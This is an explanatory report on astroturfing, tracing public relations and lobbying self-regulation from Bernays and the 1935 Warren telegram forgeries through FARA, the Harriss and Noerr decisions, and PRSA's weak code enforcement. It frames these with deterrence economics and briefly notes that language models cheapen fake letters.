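# AI-generated astroturfing and the record of self-regulation in public relations and lobbying

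## What astroturfing is and what self-regulation would need to stop it

Astroturfing is running a campaign for a paying client while hiding the client and presenting the campaign as the independent voice of citizens or customers. Companies, trade associations, political groups and governments have all done it, often with help from public relations firms and lobbyists. Astroturf campaigns include letters to legislators, comments on proposed regulations, online reviews, demonstrations, and organisations with names that suggest local citizens' groups. Over the past ninety years, legislators, prosecutors, and the public relations and lobbying industries themselves have written rules against astroturfing. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can now write the letters and invent the people who sign them very cheaply, so whether those rules ever worked is again a practical question.

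The word "astroturfing" comes from AstroTurf, a brand of artificial grass. In August 1985, Senator Lloyd Bentsen of Texas, who had received a large amount of insurers' mail opposing a proposal to tax fringe benefits and life insurance, said that a Texan could tell grass roots from "Astro Turf". Word Histories' *‘Astroturf’* (2021) has examples of the pun from as early as 1972, but people remember Bentsen's remark, which some later accounts wrongly connect with the alcohol lobby.

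### Two deceptions

Definitions of astroturfing vary. Alloing, Fournier and colleagues (2026), in *Inauthentic Authenticity*, collected 2,120 academic articles that mention the word, but only 41 had it in the title and were actually about it. Some scholars count only political campaigns, while others include fake product reviews, click farms and trolling. The political consultants' magazine *Campaigns & Elections* has a narrower definition, reproduced by the wiki CoalSwarm, of instant public support that organisers create by recruiting "uninformed activists" or by using deception to recruit people. It is unclear whether this definition covers well-informed volunteers who don't know who is paying.

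It helps to separate two lies that campaigns often combine. One is about who pays, and the other is about whether the public is real. Alloing and colleagues turn this into a matrix. They call a sponsor "sincere" if it openly presents itself as the sponsor, and "insincere" if it pretends that a movement it created arose on its own. A public is "authentic" if its members appear as themselves, and "inauthentic" if it consists of false accounts, or of people who take money to play a part. Suppose a scooter-hire company wants a city council to drop a parking rule. It has four ways to go about it:

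| | Authentic public | Inauthentic public |
|---|---|---|
| **Sincere sponsor** | The company emails its customers under its own name and asks them to write to the council. Some do. | The company runs a page, under its own logo, of tributes from riders who do not exist. |
| **Insincere sponsor** | A resident visits the site of "Neighbours for Open Streets", which the company secretly funds. An AI tool there drafts a letter, and the resident agrees with it and sends it. | The company's agency invents 400 residents and sends the council a letter from each. |

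The resident with the AI-written letter counts as an authentic public because the resident exists, holds the opinion and signs with a real name. The letter is deceptive because it hides the company's money, and using AI to write it doesn't by itself change how it is classified. If the company's name were at the top of the page, the same letter would be ordinary lobbying. It would move toward the right-hand column if the tool made up a personal story for the resident, or if the resident clicked "send" without reading it. Alloing and colleagues treat the horizontal axis as a continuum for this sort of reason, with employees who speak up under pressure from their employer and victims of identity theft somewhere along it.

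Machine-generated letters also predate language models. In 2001 Americans for Technology Leadership, a group that Microsoft helped to fund, organised letters asking state officials to go easy on the company. Two of those that reached Utah's attorney general bore the names of dead people. PRovoke Media's *In grassroots campaigns beware urge to deceive*, a piece in the public relations trade press, treats part of this as normal, since many companies and a good number of activist groups keep lists of supporters and generate letters for them to sign. Bentsen's own mail is also hard to classify. Time's *Peddling Influence* describes 7 million preprinted, postage-paid cards that the insurers' campaign sent toward Congress. Presumably real people posted most of them, and Bentsen could easily tell who was behind them.

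The other cells also have real examples. In 2014 Bell Canada encouraged its employees to support the launch of its apps in online stores, where they posted as if they were ordinary customers, and the company later paid a penalty. Friends of Glass calls itself a movement of European citizens, but a public relations agency runs it for the makers of glass bottles; its supporters are real and have been misled. A set of tweets against unionisation, supposedly from Amazon warehouse staff, plainly showed Amazon's name, but it was doubtful that the staff were real. Strictly speaking, the Amazon case is not astroturfing, since nobody hid the sponsor, but it matters for choosing a remedy. A rule that makes sponsors identify themselves would have exposed Friends of Glass but done nothing about the tweets, while a check that every speaker is a real person would have addressed the tweets but not Friends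 of Glass.

### The instruments

Self-regulation means rules that a trade writes and enforces on its own members, without a state regulator. *Industry Self-Regulation* (2015), a report from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, defines it more loosely to include schemes that a trade runs jointly with government. Five instruments recur in the history of astroturfing, and different groups control them.

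In public relations, a code is a written list of duties, usually issued by a voluntary professional association such as the Public Relations Society of America or Britain's Chartered Institute of Public Relations. It binds only members, and the heaviest penalty is normally expulsion. Neither the United States nor Britain licenses publicists, so an expelled member loses a credential and some reputation but can keep practicing.

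A lobbying register is a public list of lobbyists with their clients, spending and subjects. A trade association can keep a voluntary register, but only a legislature can make registration compulsory. Fines come mostly from courts and regulators. An association can fine its members if they have agreed to that in advance, though in the United States antitrust law often limits how far competitors may punish one another. Only whoever controls access can ban someone from it. A parliament can withdraw a pass, an agency can refuse meetings, and a social media platform or an AI company can close an account.

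### When a rule deters

According to the OECD, the success of an industry scheme depends on how strong the commitments are, how much of the industry they cover, whether participants keep them, and what happens to those who don't. This is informed opinion more than measurement, because it is based on 23 case studies that exclude failures, and most had no outside evaluation. The list needs some adjustment for astroturfing because the offence is concealment, and four conditions have to hold.

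1. Coverage: the rule binds the people who do the work. If it binds only some agencies, a sponsor can hire one of the others.
2. Detection: somebody notices that the campaign is not what it seems.
3. Proof of who paid: suspicion is common and cheap, but money can pass through an agency, a subcontractor and a non-profit before it reaches the people with the placards. A professional body cannot force a bank or a non-member to open its records.
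4. A penalty that outweighs the gain.

Economists have a standard way of writing the last condition, and the other three turn out to fit inside it. Deception does not pay when

*p* × *F* > *G*

Here *p* is the probability that the deceiver suffers the penalty, *F* is the penalty in money, including lost business, and *G* is how much more the deceiver gains by hiding the truth than by campaigning openly. The left-hand side is the expected punishment. The economist Stigler (1974) gives an example in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*: a $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction deters as much as a guaranteed loss of $100.

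The idea comes from Gary Becker's essay *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), first published in 1968, which assumes that people offend when they expect to do better that way than by spending their time and resources on something else. In the notation that Stigler quotes, the expected benefit of an offence is *p*·*U*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*)·*U*(*Y*), where *Y* is the money gained, *f* the fine, and *U* the value that the offender places on a sum of money. For someone who values every dollar equally, this simplifies to *Y* − *pf*, so the offence stops being profitable once *pf* exceeds *Y*. But a sponsor of astroturf could have campaigned openly instead, so the relevant gain is only *G*, the surplus over what the honest campaign would have brought.

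Coverage, detection and proof all sit inside *p*. Write *c* for the chance that the rule binds the deceiver at all, *d* for the chance that someone then detects the campaign, and *q* for the chance that investigators can then prove who paid. Then *p* = *c* × *d* × *q*. If each is one half, *p* is one eighth and the penalty has to exceed eight times the gain. If any of them is zero, no penalty is large enough. (Fines for fake reviews and fake public comments since 2013 make it possible to put real figures on *F*.)

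Becker reports a common view among people with judicial experience that changing the probability of punishment has more effect than changing its severity, though he admits that none of the prominent theories explained why. Stigler worries about penalties that do not rise with the offence. If a thief loses a hand for taking five dollars, he may as well take five thousand. A professional body whose only serious sanction is expulsion has this problem, since it can do no more to a member who invented ten thousand citizens than to one who invented ten.

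Stigler also points out that the risk builds up with repetition. Over *n* offences, the chance of at least one conviction is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which at *p* = 0.1 is about 65 per cent after ten campaigns. An agency that astroturfs regularly should therefore expect to be convicted eventually. A sponsor who does it once, for a very large stake, faces much less risk. The sponsor also collects most of *G*, while a code for agencies imposes *F* on the agency.

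### The chemical industry's experiment

Nobody has good figures on how much astroturfing goes on, so it is hard to test directly whether a voluntary code reduces it. The best general evidence on voluntary codes comes from the chemical industry, because American factories have to report their toxic releases every year.

The American chemical manufacturers' association adopted a code called Responsible Care in October 1989 and required every member to sign up. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people five years earlier, and over the 1980s the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. The code contained more than a hundred management practices but no emission limits. A firm could meet the duty of "ongoing reduction" of waste by using less paper in its offices. One of the association's board members called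 the code's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Members graded their own progress once a year, nobody outside checked, and the association had expelled no one for falling short.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether this was enough. They took emissions of 246 chemicals from 3,606 facilities, belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996, and weighted each chemical by its toxicity. They scored each facility by the gap between its actual emissions and their estimate of what a plant of that size in that line of business would normally emit. Then they looked at which firms joined and which facilities improved.

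Firms were more likely to join if they were dirtier, larger or better known. Members improved no faster than non-members. In the simpler statistical models they improved more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, and they do not claim that the programme did harm. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, but the faster decline after 1990 was among firms that had not joined.

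King and Lenox see two problems here. Poor performers join to hide among better ones (adverse selection), and members who know that nobody is checking adopt the code without making the effort to follow it (moral hazard). They also contrast chemical firms with fishermen, who have a direct reason to police each other because they run out of fish if they overfish. Chemical firms that pollute lose only their reputation, which an association can protect by working on public perception instead of on the pollution. This point applies with some force to public relations, because publicists work on public perception for a living.

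The study has weaknesses. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, re-examined the question using 3,278 plants and data up to 2001. Comparing members with non-members is difficult because firms choose whether to join, perhaps because they already expect improvement to be hard or easy. One of their solutions used the circumstances of a firm's other plants. Local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might push the whole of Dow into the programme, but it should not directly affect emissions from a Dow plant in Louisiana. With this method, they found that members' plants raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent relative to comparable plants outside the programme. An earlier version of the paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, had found no reduction in pollution per employee, and an increase of 7 to 9 per cent in air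 pollution only in some versions of the model. The size of the harm is therefore uncertain, but the finding that the programme did not reduce pollution looks solid.

The same two economists found the opposite for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a cut of 69 per cent. Matching members with similar non-members gave a smaller reduction of 0.66 per 100. A plausible reason the code worked for accidents but not emissions is that an accident is visible and hurts the firm that has it, so the code helped managers do something they already wanted to do. Astroturfing looks more like emissions, because it is hard to see from outside and the firm profits from it.

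In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry responded to criticism by pointing to a new management system and a security programme with outside verification. From 2005, members also had to obtain third-party certification. King, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, cites a federal report that credited the research with directly helping to improve the programme. But Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no average effect of certification on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on accidents either. An inspector may raise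 the chance of detection in the formula, but that does little if *F* stays close to zero.

King and Lenox warn against generalising too far from the chemical industry, but evidence from the food industry points the same way. Erzse and colleagues concluded that voluntary pledges by food and drink companies in poorer countries failed to reduce people's exposure to unhealthy products and served to head off regulation, as reported in Ingredients Network's *Voluntary actions by industry ‘ineffective’ for public health, warns ‘realist review’*. The OECD, however, credits industry schemes with success against spam. It also describes schemes in financial services that a business must join to get its operating licence, which means that every licensed business is covered and the rules are backed by a real penalty.

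King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with a success, the American nuclear industry's own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The institute had few members, they hardly competed with one another, and a government regulator backed it. It twice sent its assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which ordered a shutdown in one of those cases.

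## Fake telegrams, front groups and the first laws, 1930s to 1961

American publicists were organising public support for paying clients long before their main professional body adopted its first code of conduct in 1950. By then, Congress had passed three disclosure laws aimed at hidden persuasion.

### Bernays's committees

Edward Bernays, a New York publicist who helped turn press agentry into a consulting business, discovered his method in 1913 while helping to edit a medical journal. The actor Richard Bennett wanted to stage *Damaged Goods*, a French play about syphilis that the police might well have closed. Bernays formed a sponsoring committee under the journal's name, called it the Sociological Fund, and invited prominent people to join. Their support made the play a matter of public health, and it opened without trouble.

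He later used the method for commercial clients. His book *Propaganda* (1928) gives the example of a firm that wants to sell more bacon. An old-fashioned salesman would repeatedly tell people to eat bacon. Bernays's salesman asks who influences people's eating habits, decides that physicians do, and persuades them to say in public that bacon is wholesome.

Bernays defended this openly. He argued that modern life presents people with more questions than they can study, so they follow the groups they belong to and the leaders they trust. Somebody would always try to win over those leaders, he reasoned, and good causes could hire a publicist as easily as bad ones. He drew the line at deliberate lies and at aims the propagandist knew to be harmful to the public.

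This is a reasonable defence against the charge of inventing a public, since the physicians exist and may well believe what they say about bacon. But readers trust them partly because they assume no meat packer prompted them to speak, and Bernays's rule against lying doesn't require anyone to correct that assumption.

### The Warren telegrams

A cruder tactic is to fabricate public opinion outright, and the best-known early case comes from the fight over the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935. A few holding companies controlled much of America's gas and electricity through pyramids of subsidiaries. Senator Burton Wheeler and Representative Sam Rayburn introduced a bill against them that February. According to HistoryNet, the industry put most of its effort into fighting a clause known as the "death sentence". Karst's *Public Utility Holding Company Act 49 Stat. 803 (1935)* explains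 that the clause authorised dissolving any company that could not show within five years that it served an efficient local function.

By the end of June, Congress had received more than 800,000 letters and telegrams against the bill (Beito, *New Deal Mass Surveillance*, 2018). The House then voted down the death sentence. President Roosevelt sent an aide to ask Wheeler to investigate the opposition campaign. Wheeler didn't want to look like a prosecutor, so he suggested Hugo Black of Alabama, who didn't mind the role. The Senate set up a committee under Black on 11 July. His first witness, the head of the utility executives' committee, gave him no useful information.

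The breakthrough came when Denis Driscoll, a congressman from Pennsylvania, reported receiving a suspicious number of telegrams from the small town of Warren, many of them from people whose surnames began with B. On 16 July the manager of a telegraph office in Warren told the committee that a representative of a utility holding company had written the texts, put names from the city directory on 1,300 messages and paid to send them, according to United Press Association's *Utility Companies*. *Bogus Telegrams*, another report of the same testimony, adds that the representative had apparently consulted none of the people named. The company was Associated Gas & Electric. Its representative in Warren admitted sending hundreds of unauthorised telegrams, TIME reported, and witnesses from York, Pennsylvania, testified that a subsidiary had prepared some 2,000 more.

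The forgery was careless. The names included a run of B's, which would make sense if someone had worked through a directory in order, and one man had paid for the telegrams at one counter. Federal rules also required telegraph companies to keep copies of what they sent, so a committee with subpoena power could read them.

It is harder to say how much of the protest was fake. According to the U.S. Senate's *Hugo Black Lobby Investigation*, Black proved that private citizens had paid for only three of some 15,000 telegrams, but a company can pay for a telegram that a real shareholder agreed to send. Wendell Willkie, a utility executive who later ran for president, called the forgeries an "infinitesimal percentage" of the protests. He may have been right, since the 3,300 or so messages from Warren and York come to about 0.4 per cent of the 800,000, and even Black's 15,000 would be under 2 per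 cent. That didn't help his industry much, because the discovery of the forgeries put every later witness on the defensive, and that August Congress passed the act with a softened death sentence clause.

Black then used the forgeries to justify a much wider investigation. He obtained tax returns, including those of a hostile columnist and two congressmen who had opposed the bill. With the help of the Federal Communications Commission, his staff read telegrams sent through Washington between February and September 1935, going through 35,000 to 50,000 a day for nearly three months. Beito, whose account is unfriendly to the committee, thinks a total of five million is plausible. The staff copied about 13,000 of them. Most of the senders did not know about the search until early 1936, when Western Union began to warn customers whose messages the committee had subpoenaed.

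A Chicago law firm sued, and in March 1936 a judge barred Western Union from handing over the firm's telegrams. The publisher William Randolph Hearst sued too. That November an appeals court held that the Commission had acted without legal authority, but that the court had no power to make the Senate return anything. The American Civil Liberties Union had sided with Hearst, and the House had voted 153 to 137 against paying the committee's lawyer. The committee never met again under Black.

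The inquiry did some damage to front groups. The Farmers' Independence Council presented itself as a farmers' organisation, but Black showed that many of its leaders were not farmers and that important donors also had ties to the American Liberty League, a group of wealthy opponents of Roosevelt. By the autumn of 1936 the council's representative was reporting that the Republican Party wanted to keep its distance. Exposure was the only penalty, and it seems to have worked on this group, which depended on politicians' willingness to be associated with it. But exposing the group required the power to compel access to private papers, and Black lost most of his support by using that power.

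The legal result was modest. Section 12(i) of the 1935 act required disclosure from people who lobbied for the holding companies. Two wider lobbying bills failed in the same Congress, according to the court in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Morgan Lewis & Bockius*. The U.S. Senate credits Black with the first congressional system for registering lobbyists, though it covered only one industry. Congress did not pass a general lobbying law until 1946.

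### Registering foreign agents

The next disclosure law was a response to publicity work for Nazi Germany. In 1934 a House committee heard that Ivy Lee, then probably the most famous publicist in the country, was advising the German chemical combine I.G. Farben for $25,000 a year on improving American opinion of Germany. Carl Byoir's firm, another large New York agency, had a contract to promote German tourism. The committee recommended requiring publicists for foreign interests to register, and Congress passed the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) in 1938. Its drafters hoped that a "spotlight of pitiless publicity" would deter propaganda, a phrase that Caplin & Drysdale's *Your Guide to Foreign Agents Registration Act Rules* quotes from the House report.

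FARA lets agents speak for foreign clients but requires them to register and to disclose the client and the work. The client can be a government, a political party, a company or a private person, but it must be foreign, so the act would not have applied to Associated Gas & Electric.

Congress later narrowed the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA). The largest revision, in 1966, shifted the law's emphasis from propaganda to lobbying for economic advantage and tightened the definition of an agent. Since the lobbying act of 1995, many agents of foreign companies have been able to register as ordinary lobbyists instead. The Justice Department brought only seven criminal cases under FARA between 1966 and 2015, so *p*, in the notation of the previous section, is very small.

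Prosecutions became more common after that, and then the department pulled back. In February 2025, a memorandum from the Attorney General limited criminal charges to conduct resembling traditional espionage, according to Morrison Foerster's *New Advisory Opinions Expand FARA's Reach*. But the firm also found that the department's advisory opinions read the act more broadly. The Attorney General also disbanded the Foreign Influence Task Force, and *The Foreign Agents Registration Act*, by Danilewitz, Chakravarty and colleagues, describes de-emphasis as the theme of 2025.

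The Justice Department sent mixed signals about enforcement in 2026. In August it said it intended to finish a long revision of its regulations. Covington's *DOJ Signals It Will Move Forward with Significant Revisions to FARA Regulations* (2026) quotes the plan to "expand the availability of exemptions" on which corporations and law firms commonly rely, and to clarify the labelling of digital media. On 16 September the department publicly warned about penalties, citing covert funding and false affiliations among its examples. Wiley's *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents* (2026) takes this as a possible sign of more enforcement after a quiet year, and Cohen, Petersen and Burbage, in *DOJ Tightens FARA Enforcement*, already see an increasingly aggressive approach. Law firms that sell compliance advice have some reason to stress the risk, however. Law360's *DOJ To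 Drop Foreign Agent Case Against Ex-CIA Analyst* reports that by October the department had agreed to drop its case against a former CIA analyst accused of secretly helping South Korea in exchange for gifts. A publicist who hides a foreign client could still face prosecution in late 2026, but the written policy makes a criminal charge unlikely unless the work looks like spying.

### The lobbying act of 1946 and *Harriss*

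The Federal Regulation of Lobbying Act of 1946 finally covered domestic campaigns in general. Anyone who received or spent money to influence legislation had to file quarterly reports naming each contributor of $500 or more and each recipient of $10 or more. Paid lobbyists had to register with Congress and state who employed them and how much they were paid. Anyone convicted under the act was banned from lobbying for three years, and breaking the ban was a felony.

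The committee reports on the bill described three classes of lobbyist. The first was people who never visit the Capitol but "initiate propaganda from all over the country" in letters and telegrams, a description that seems to fit the utilities' campaign. These lobbyists could continue if they disclosed where their money came from and how they spent it.

The test case concerned farm prices. The government charged a commodity interest called the National Farm Committee and several individuals, including Georgia's commissioner of agriculture, with failing to report or register. They had allegedly paid people to talk to members of Congress and organized a letter-writing campaign. A district court dismissed the charges because it considered the act unconstitutional. Burton Wheeler, the former senator whose bill the Warren telegrams had targeted, represented one defendant, Harriss, on appeal.

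The U.S. Supreme Court, in *United States v. Harriss* (1954), saved the act by five votes to three, but only by shrinking it. The difficulty was the text, which covered attempts to influence legislation "directly or indirectly". Taken literally, that could catch a newspaper advertisement or a speech to a union meeting. A criminal law has to give fair warning of what it forbids, and one that touches speech and petition has to be narrower still. Chief Justice Earl Warren therefore read it as covering only a person who met three conditions:

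1. The person solicited, collected or received money or something else of value.
2. One of the main purposes of the person, or of the money, was to influence legislation in Congress.
3. The intended method was direct communication with members of Congress.

Warren counted pressure through "an artificially stimulated letter campaign" as direct, so the act still covered paying for a flood of letters to Congress, at least on paper. It no longer covered campaigns aimed at the general public, even those meant to change a vote. It also excluded companies that spent their own revenue and collected no money for lobbying, although an agent they paid might be covered. Justice Robert Jackson complained in dissent that the greater evils probably lay in how lobbyists spent money rather than in how they raised it, and noted that six of the counts dealt only with spending.

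Justice William Douglas also dissented, and Hugo Black, by then on the Court, joined him. Douglas pointed out that the words "direct communication" do not appear in the act. He thought the majority had rewritten it, and that people who had merely exercised their right to speak could not have known how the Court would interpret it.

Both sides accepted that Congress could expose the interests behind astroturfing. Warren wrote that legislators need to be able to judge the pressures on them, or special interests "masquerading as proponents of the public weal" may drown out the public. Congress could therefore ask who was paying whom, and how much. Douglas said he did not mean to deny Congress the power to expose the real principals behind people who pose as speaking for the public, but he wanted a statute drafted precisely enough to do that. Congress left the act as the Court had narrowed it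 until 1995.

### Carl Byoir in court

Carl Byoir, whose firm had promoted German tourism, was central to two large antitrust cases. The Sherman Act of 1890, America's main antitrust law, forbids conspiracies to restrain trade and attempts to monopolise it. Although the act was never meant to regulate honesty, it was the strongest measure anyone tried against a public relations firm in the 1940s and 1950s.

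The first case involved the Great Atlantic and Pacific Tea Company, or A&P, the grocery chain. In the late 1930s Representative Wright Patman proposed a tax that would have put large chains out of business. The Counter's *The wild story of how America almost banned chain grocery stores* describes how A&P paid for a campaign to win over the chains' opponents one group at a time. A&P bargained openly with unions, signing contracts at its stores in Washington and Chicago, and in return, TIME reported, the American Federation of Labor agreed to oppose the tax. Byoir's side of the campaign was less open. It included the National Consumers Tax Commission, a network of housewives' study groups funded by A&P. The tax failed. In a newspaper advertisement years later, A&P (1949) recalled that "the public rallied to our support" but did not mention its own role in organising that support.

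The government won an antitrust prosecution against A&P in the 1940s, with Byoir and one of his companies among the defendants. The case concerned how A&P bought and priced its goods, including selling below cost in some areas and making up the difference in others. According to LexPlug's *United States v. New York Great Atlantic & Pacific Tea Co*, Byoir's role included forming and directing a body called "Super-Coop" to control fruit and vegetable shippers. The offence was interference in a market, not the use of front groups for political campaigns such as organising housewives against a tax bill. The second case showed how much that distinction mattered.

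By the late 1940s railroads were losing long-distance freight to trucks. A group of eastern railroads interviewed several public relations firms. Every firm proposed what the trade called the third-party technique, circulating the client's material as the spontaneous view of independent people and civic groups. The railroads hired Byoir. In 1951, a year after the publicists' first code, the Pennsylvania legislature took up a "Fair Truck Bill" to allow heavier loads. The bill passed, but the governor vetoed it.

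Forty-one truckers and their association sued 24 railroads, the railroad presidents' association and Byoir's firm in April 1953. The trial judge found that the railroads had set out to destroy a competitor and had deceived officials through the third-party technique. He awarded the association substantial damages and issued an injunction that barred the railroads from publishing anything against the truckers, even under their own names. The truckers had also used fronts, getting people from other industries to write to legislators without revealing who had asked them, but the judge excused this as self-defence. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit, in *Noerr Motor Freight, Inc.*, upheld his decision.

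In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight, Inc.* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the judgment without a dissent. Hugo Black, who as a senator had become well known for exposing the Warren telegrams, wrote the opinion.

- If a valid law restrains trade, the restraint is the government's act, and the Sherman Act does not apply to it.
- Asking for such a law cannot then be a violation either, even when competitors ask together. It is unlike fixing prices or organising a boycott. Representative government depends on people telling officials what they want, and Black would not lightly assume that Congress had meant to invade the right of petition.
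- A selfish motive changes nothing. People with money at stake often know most about a subject, and excluding them would deprive the government of information.
- Deception doesn't change the result. Black agreed that the third-party technique fell "far short of the ethical standards generally approved in this country". But the Sherman Act's ethical code, so far as it had one, condemned restraints of trade and left political activity alone.
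- Nor did the harm to the truckers' reputation. Almost any campaign for a law will hurt its opponents, so punishing that harm would amount to banning such campaigns.

He allowed one exception. The Sherman Act can apply to a "sham", meaning a publicity campaign that only pretends to seek government action and is really a cover for direct interference with a competitor's business. The exception did not cover the railroads' campaign, because they had plainly wanted the veto.

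Black's worry is easy to understand, because one side in a political dispute had used a business law to win an injunction that silenced the other side altogether. His reasoning about deception is weaker. If officials need to hear what people want, as Black argued, then a front group damages the process he was protecting, because it misinforms officials about who wants it. Warren had made nearly the same point in *Harriss*. Black avoided the conflict by ruling only on what the Sherman Act prohibits, and in a footnote he declined to decide whether the First Amendment protected the railroads' campaign.

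*Noerr* therefore did not establish a right to astroturf. Congress and the states could still require disclosure, within the limits of *Harriss*, and the Court did not consider laws against fraud or the use of other people's names. The Court returned to the constitutional question in *California Motor Transport* (1972), treating approaches to courts and agencies as part of the right of petition. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, it held that this right did not necessarily protect companies that combined to deter others from "free and unlimited access" to those bodies.

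But *Noerr* did remove a promising enforcer, the business rival. A rival has a strong reason to find out who is behind a front group, can force the other side to produce documents in a lawsuit, and can collect three times its losses under antitrust law. The truckers had already done the hard work of uncovering the campaign and proving it, and their evidence even included the sales pitches of the agencies that lost the contract to Byoir. After 1961, a competitor in their position had to sue under some other law.

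## The American public relations code and its enforcement, 1950 to 2000

Publicists founded the Public Relations Society of America (PRSA) in 1948 and adopted a code of professional standards in 1950. PRSA tried to enforce the code against its members for most of the next half-century, and gave up in 2000.

From the start, the code was partly about the trade's reputation. *PRSA & Ethics*, a history by two PRSA insiders, Whitman and Guthrie, describes the code's first subject as the publicist's "good character and reputation". Early members worried about misrepresentation of facts and gifts to journalists. They also worried about unfair competition and leaks of confidential information, which mostly hurt other publicists and their clients.

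Browning (2018), in *Ethics and the Profession*, studied speeches given between 1936 and 1964 by publicists and people who worked alongside them. The speakers repeatedly called for truthful communication, but they also valued loyalty to the employer and had few qualms about persuasion. In 1952 PRSA's president, Ed Lipscomb, told practitioners that "we have not done what we could". He meant that they had failed to defend business against high taxes and social security. According to Browning, the code did not refer directly to a publicist's dual duty to the employer and the public interest until the late 1980s.

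### The path of a complaint

In 1959 PRSA required members to help enforce the code. Its bylaws created six-judge judicial panels for PRSA's districts and gave the board of directors the final decision. In 1962 PRSA added a nine-member Grievance Board to act as a "watch dog". This board looked into complaints from non-members and violations it suspected.

The 1963 revision brought astroturfing within the code by addressing front groups, third-party organisations, and special interests that members failed to disclose. Two years earlier, the Supreme Court had decided *Noerr*, the case about the railroads' campaign against the truckers. By 1966 PRSA had issued official interpretations of the code. One set covered political work, and another warned members not to damage an opponent's reputation with false or misleading information.

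Suppose that in 1975 a newspaper editor suspected a local publicist, a PRSA member, of running a taxpayers' league for a property developer. The editor could write to the Grievance Board, which since 1970 had been able to ask a member for an explanation through a lawyer's letter. Depending on the reply, the board might investigate or just put the letters in the member's confidential file. It could settle a minor case itself, while a serious one could go to a judicial panel and then to the directors. PRSA could not force the developer, who was not a member, to produce a bank statement at any stage.

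The editor's readers would probably never hear about it from PRSA either, because the bylaws banned publicity about the Grievance Board's actions. Michael Cherenson, who chaired PRSA in 2009, wrote on the PRSA blog that all case information had been confidential and even the accused could not see it. That is hard to reconcile with the "due process" that Whitman and Guthrie say the bylaws provided.

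Outsiders can read a little of the testimony from one hearing because it appears in a congressional record, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Activities of Agents of Foreign Principals in U.S* (1963). In May 1963 Julius Klein, an international publicist, appeared before PRSA's Western Judicial Panel in Chicago. He complained that a letter someone had handed out lent credence to newspaper reports that the Senate committee was investigating him, when, he said, it had only asked for his views. So the panels did hear people in person, and at least one hearing touched on work for foreign clients, which Congress was already asking about.

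Secrecy protects innocent publicists, whom an accusation can ruin. But it had a serious drawback in astroturfing cases, because exposure is much of the remedy. Once a local council knows that a developer is paying for a taxpayers' league, the league loses most of its value. In the 1930s, Hugo Black had damaged the Farmers' Independence Council just by showing who was behind it. Under secret proceedings, PRSA could in principle have punished a publicist while the front group carried on.

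### Eleven sanctions

Over fifty years PRSA considered 232 cases, fewer than five a year. According to Whitman and Guthrie, it investigated more than 65 per cent of them and imposed 11 formal sanctions. Six of the 11 came before 1973 and followed court findings. PRSA's own investigations led to only five sanctions, all between 1974 and 2000.

In 2009, Cherenson gave a lower figure of four formal sanctions in 232 cases. He may have left out the six that relied on courts, but the two counts would still differ by one. On either count, PRSA penalised a member in fewer than one case in twenty. Cherenson also wrote that PRSA had investigated all 232 cases, while Whitman and Guthrie say it only considered that many. Fitzpatrick (2002), in *Evolving Standards in Public Relations*, traces fifty years of the codes and their enforcement, and gives concerns about enforcement as one reason for the 2000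 rewrite.

That rate alone doesn't prove the system was lax. Whitman and Guthrie say that most of the allegations were groundless, in which case a fair tribunal would have acquitted most of the accused. They also say that most early complaints were about business practices, and fewer about ethics. They call the system "clearly unworkable", but they are defending the code that replaced it, and outsiders can't check their judgment of the complaints while the files stay closed.

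The small number of cases is stronger evidence. PRSA surveyed its members by post in early 2000 and received 2,099 replies. About 30 per cent of respondents had observed misconduct, close to the national average for workers, and 53 per cent of that misconduct was reported to somebody. Taken at face value, these figures imply over 300 reports from respondents to one survey, more than PRSA's whole caseload since 1950. Most of those reports presumably went to employers, and many must have concerned matters outside the code. Even so, very little of what members saw seems to have reached PRSA. Half of the respondents said they felt pressure to compromise their ethical standards, compared with 13 per cent nationally.

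The complaints that reached PRSA also help explain why it did so little about front groups. Marisa Vallbona, the ethics officer of PRSA's San Diego chapter, lists several in PRSA's *Pull Stunts Like That and Word Spreads Fast …*. Someone rang a rival agency's staff, spread rumours about their boss and tried to hire them on the spot. An agency passed off another's work as its own. An employee gathered data at her agency and then tried to sabotage it. In each case a publicist had suffered a loss and knew who had caused it. These complaints date from after PRSA stopped enforcing the code, but they fit Whitman and Guthrie's description of the earlier ones.

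There is no such complainant when a front group succeeds. The client is satisfied, the agency gets its fee, and the officials and readers don't know they have been misled. The duty to report was meant to fill this gap, but it required members to inform in secret on an employer or colleague over something that had not harmed them. They had much less reason to investigate than the truckers in *Noerr*.

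### Leaving before the verdict

PRSA had authority only over its members, and a member could escape it by resigning. Speaking from memory, Vallbona believes that only one person was ever ousted, after a felony conviction, and says that even he resigned before the board could ask him to leave. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the count of 11, since a formal sanction need not be an expulsion.

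Because members could resign to avoid a worse penalty, *F* (in the notation of the first section) could never be much more than the value of belonging to PRSA. Damage to the member's reputation would normally make up most of such a penalty, but the publicity ban removed most of that damage. Even if PRSA had caught every front group, the code would have deterred only publicists who valued membership more than the client's account.

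### Four front groups

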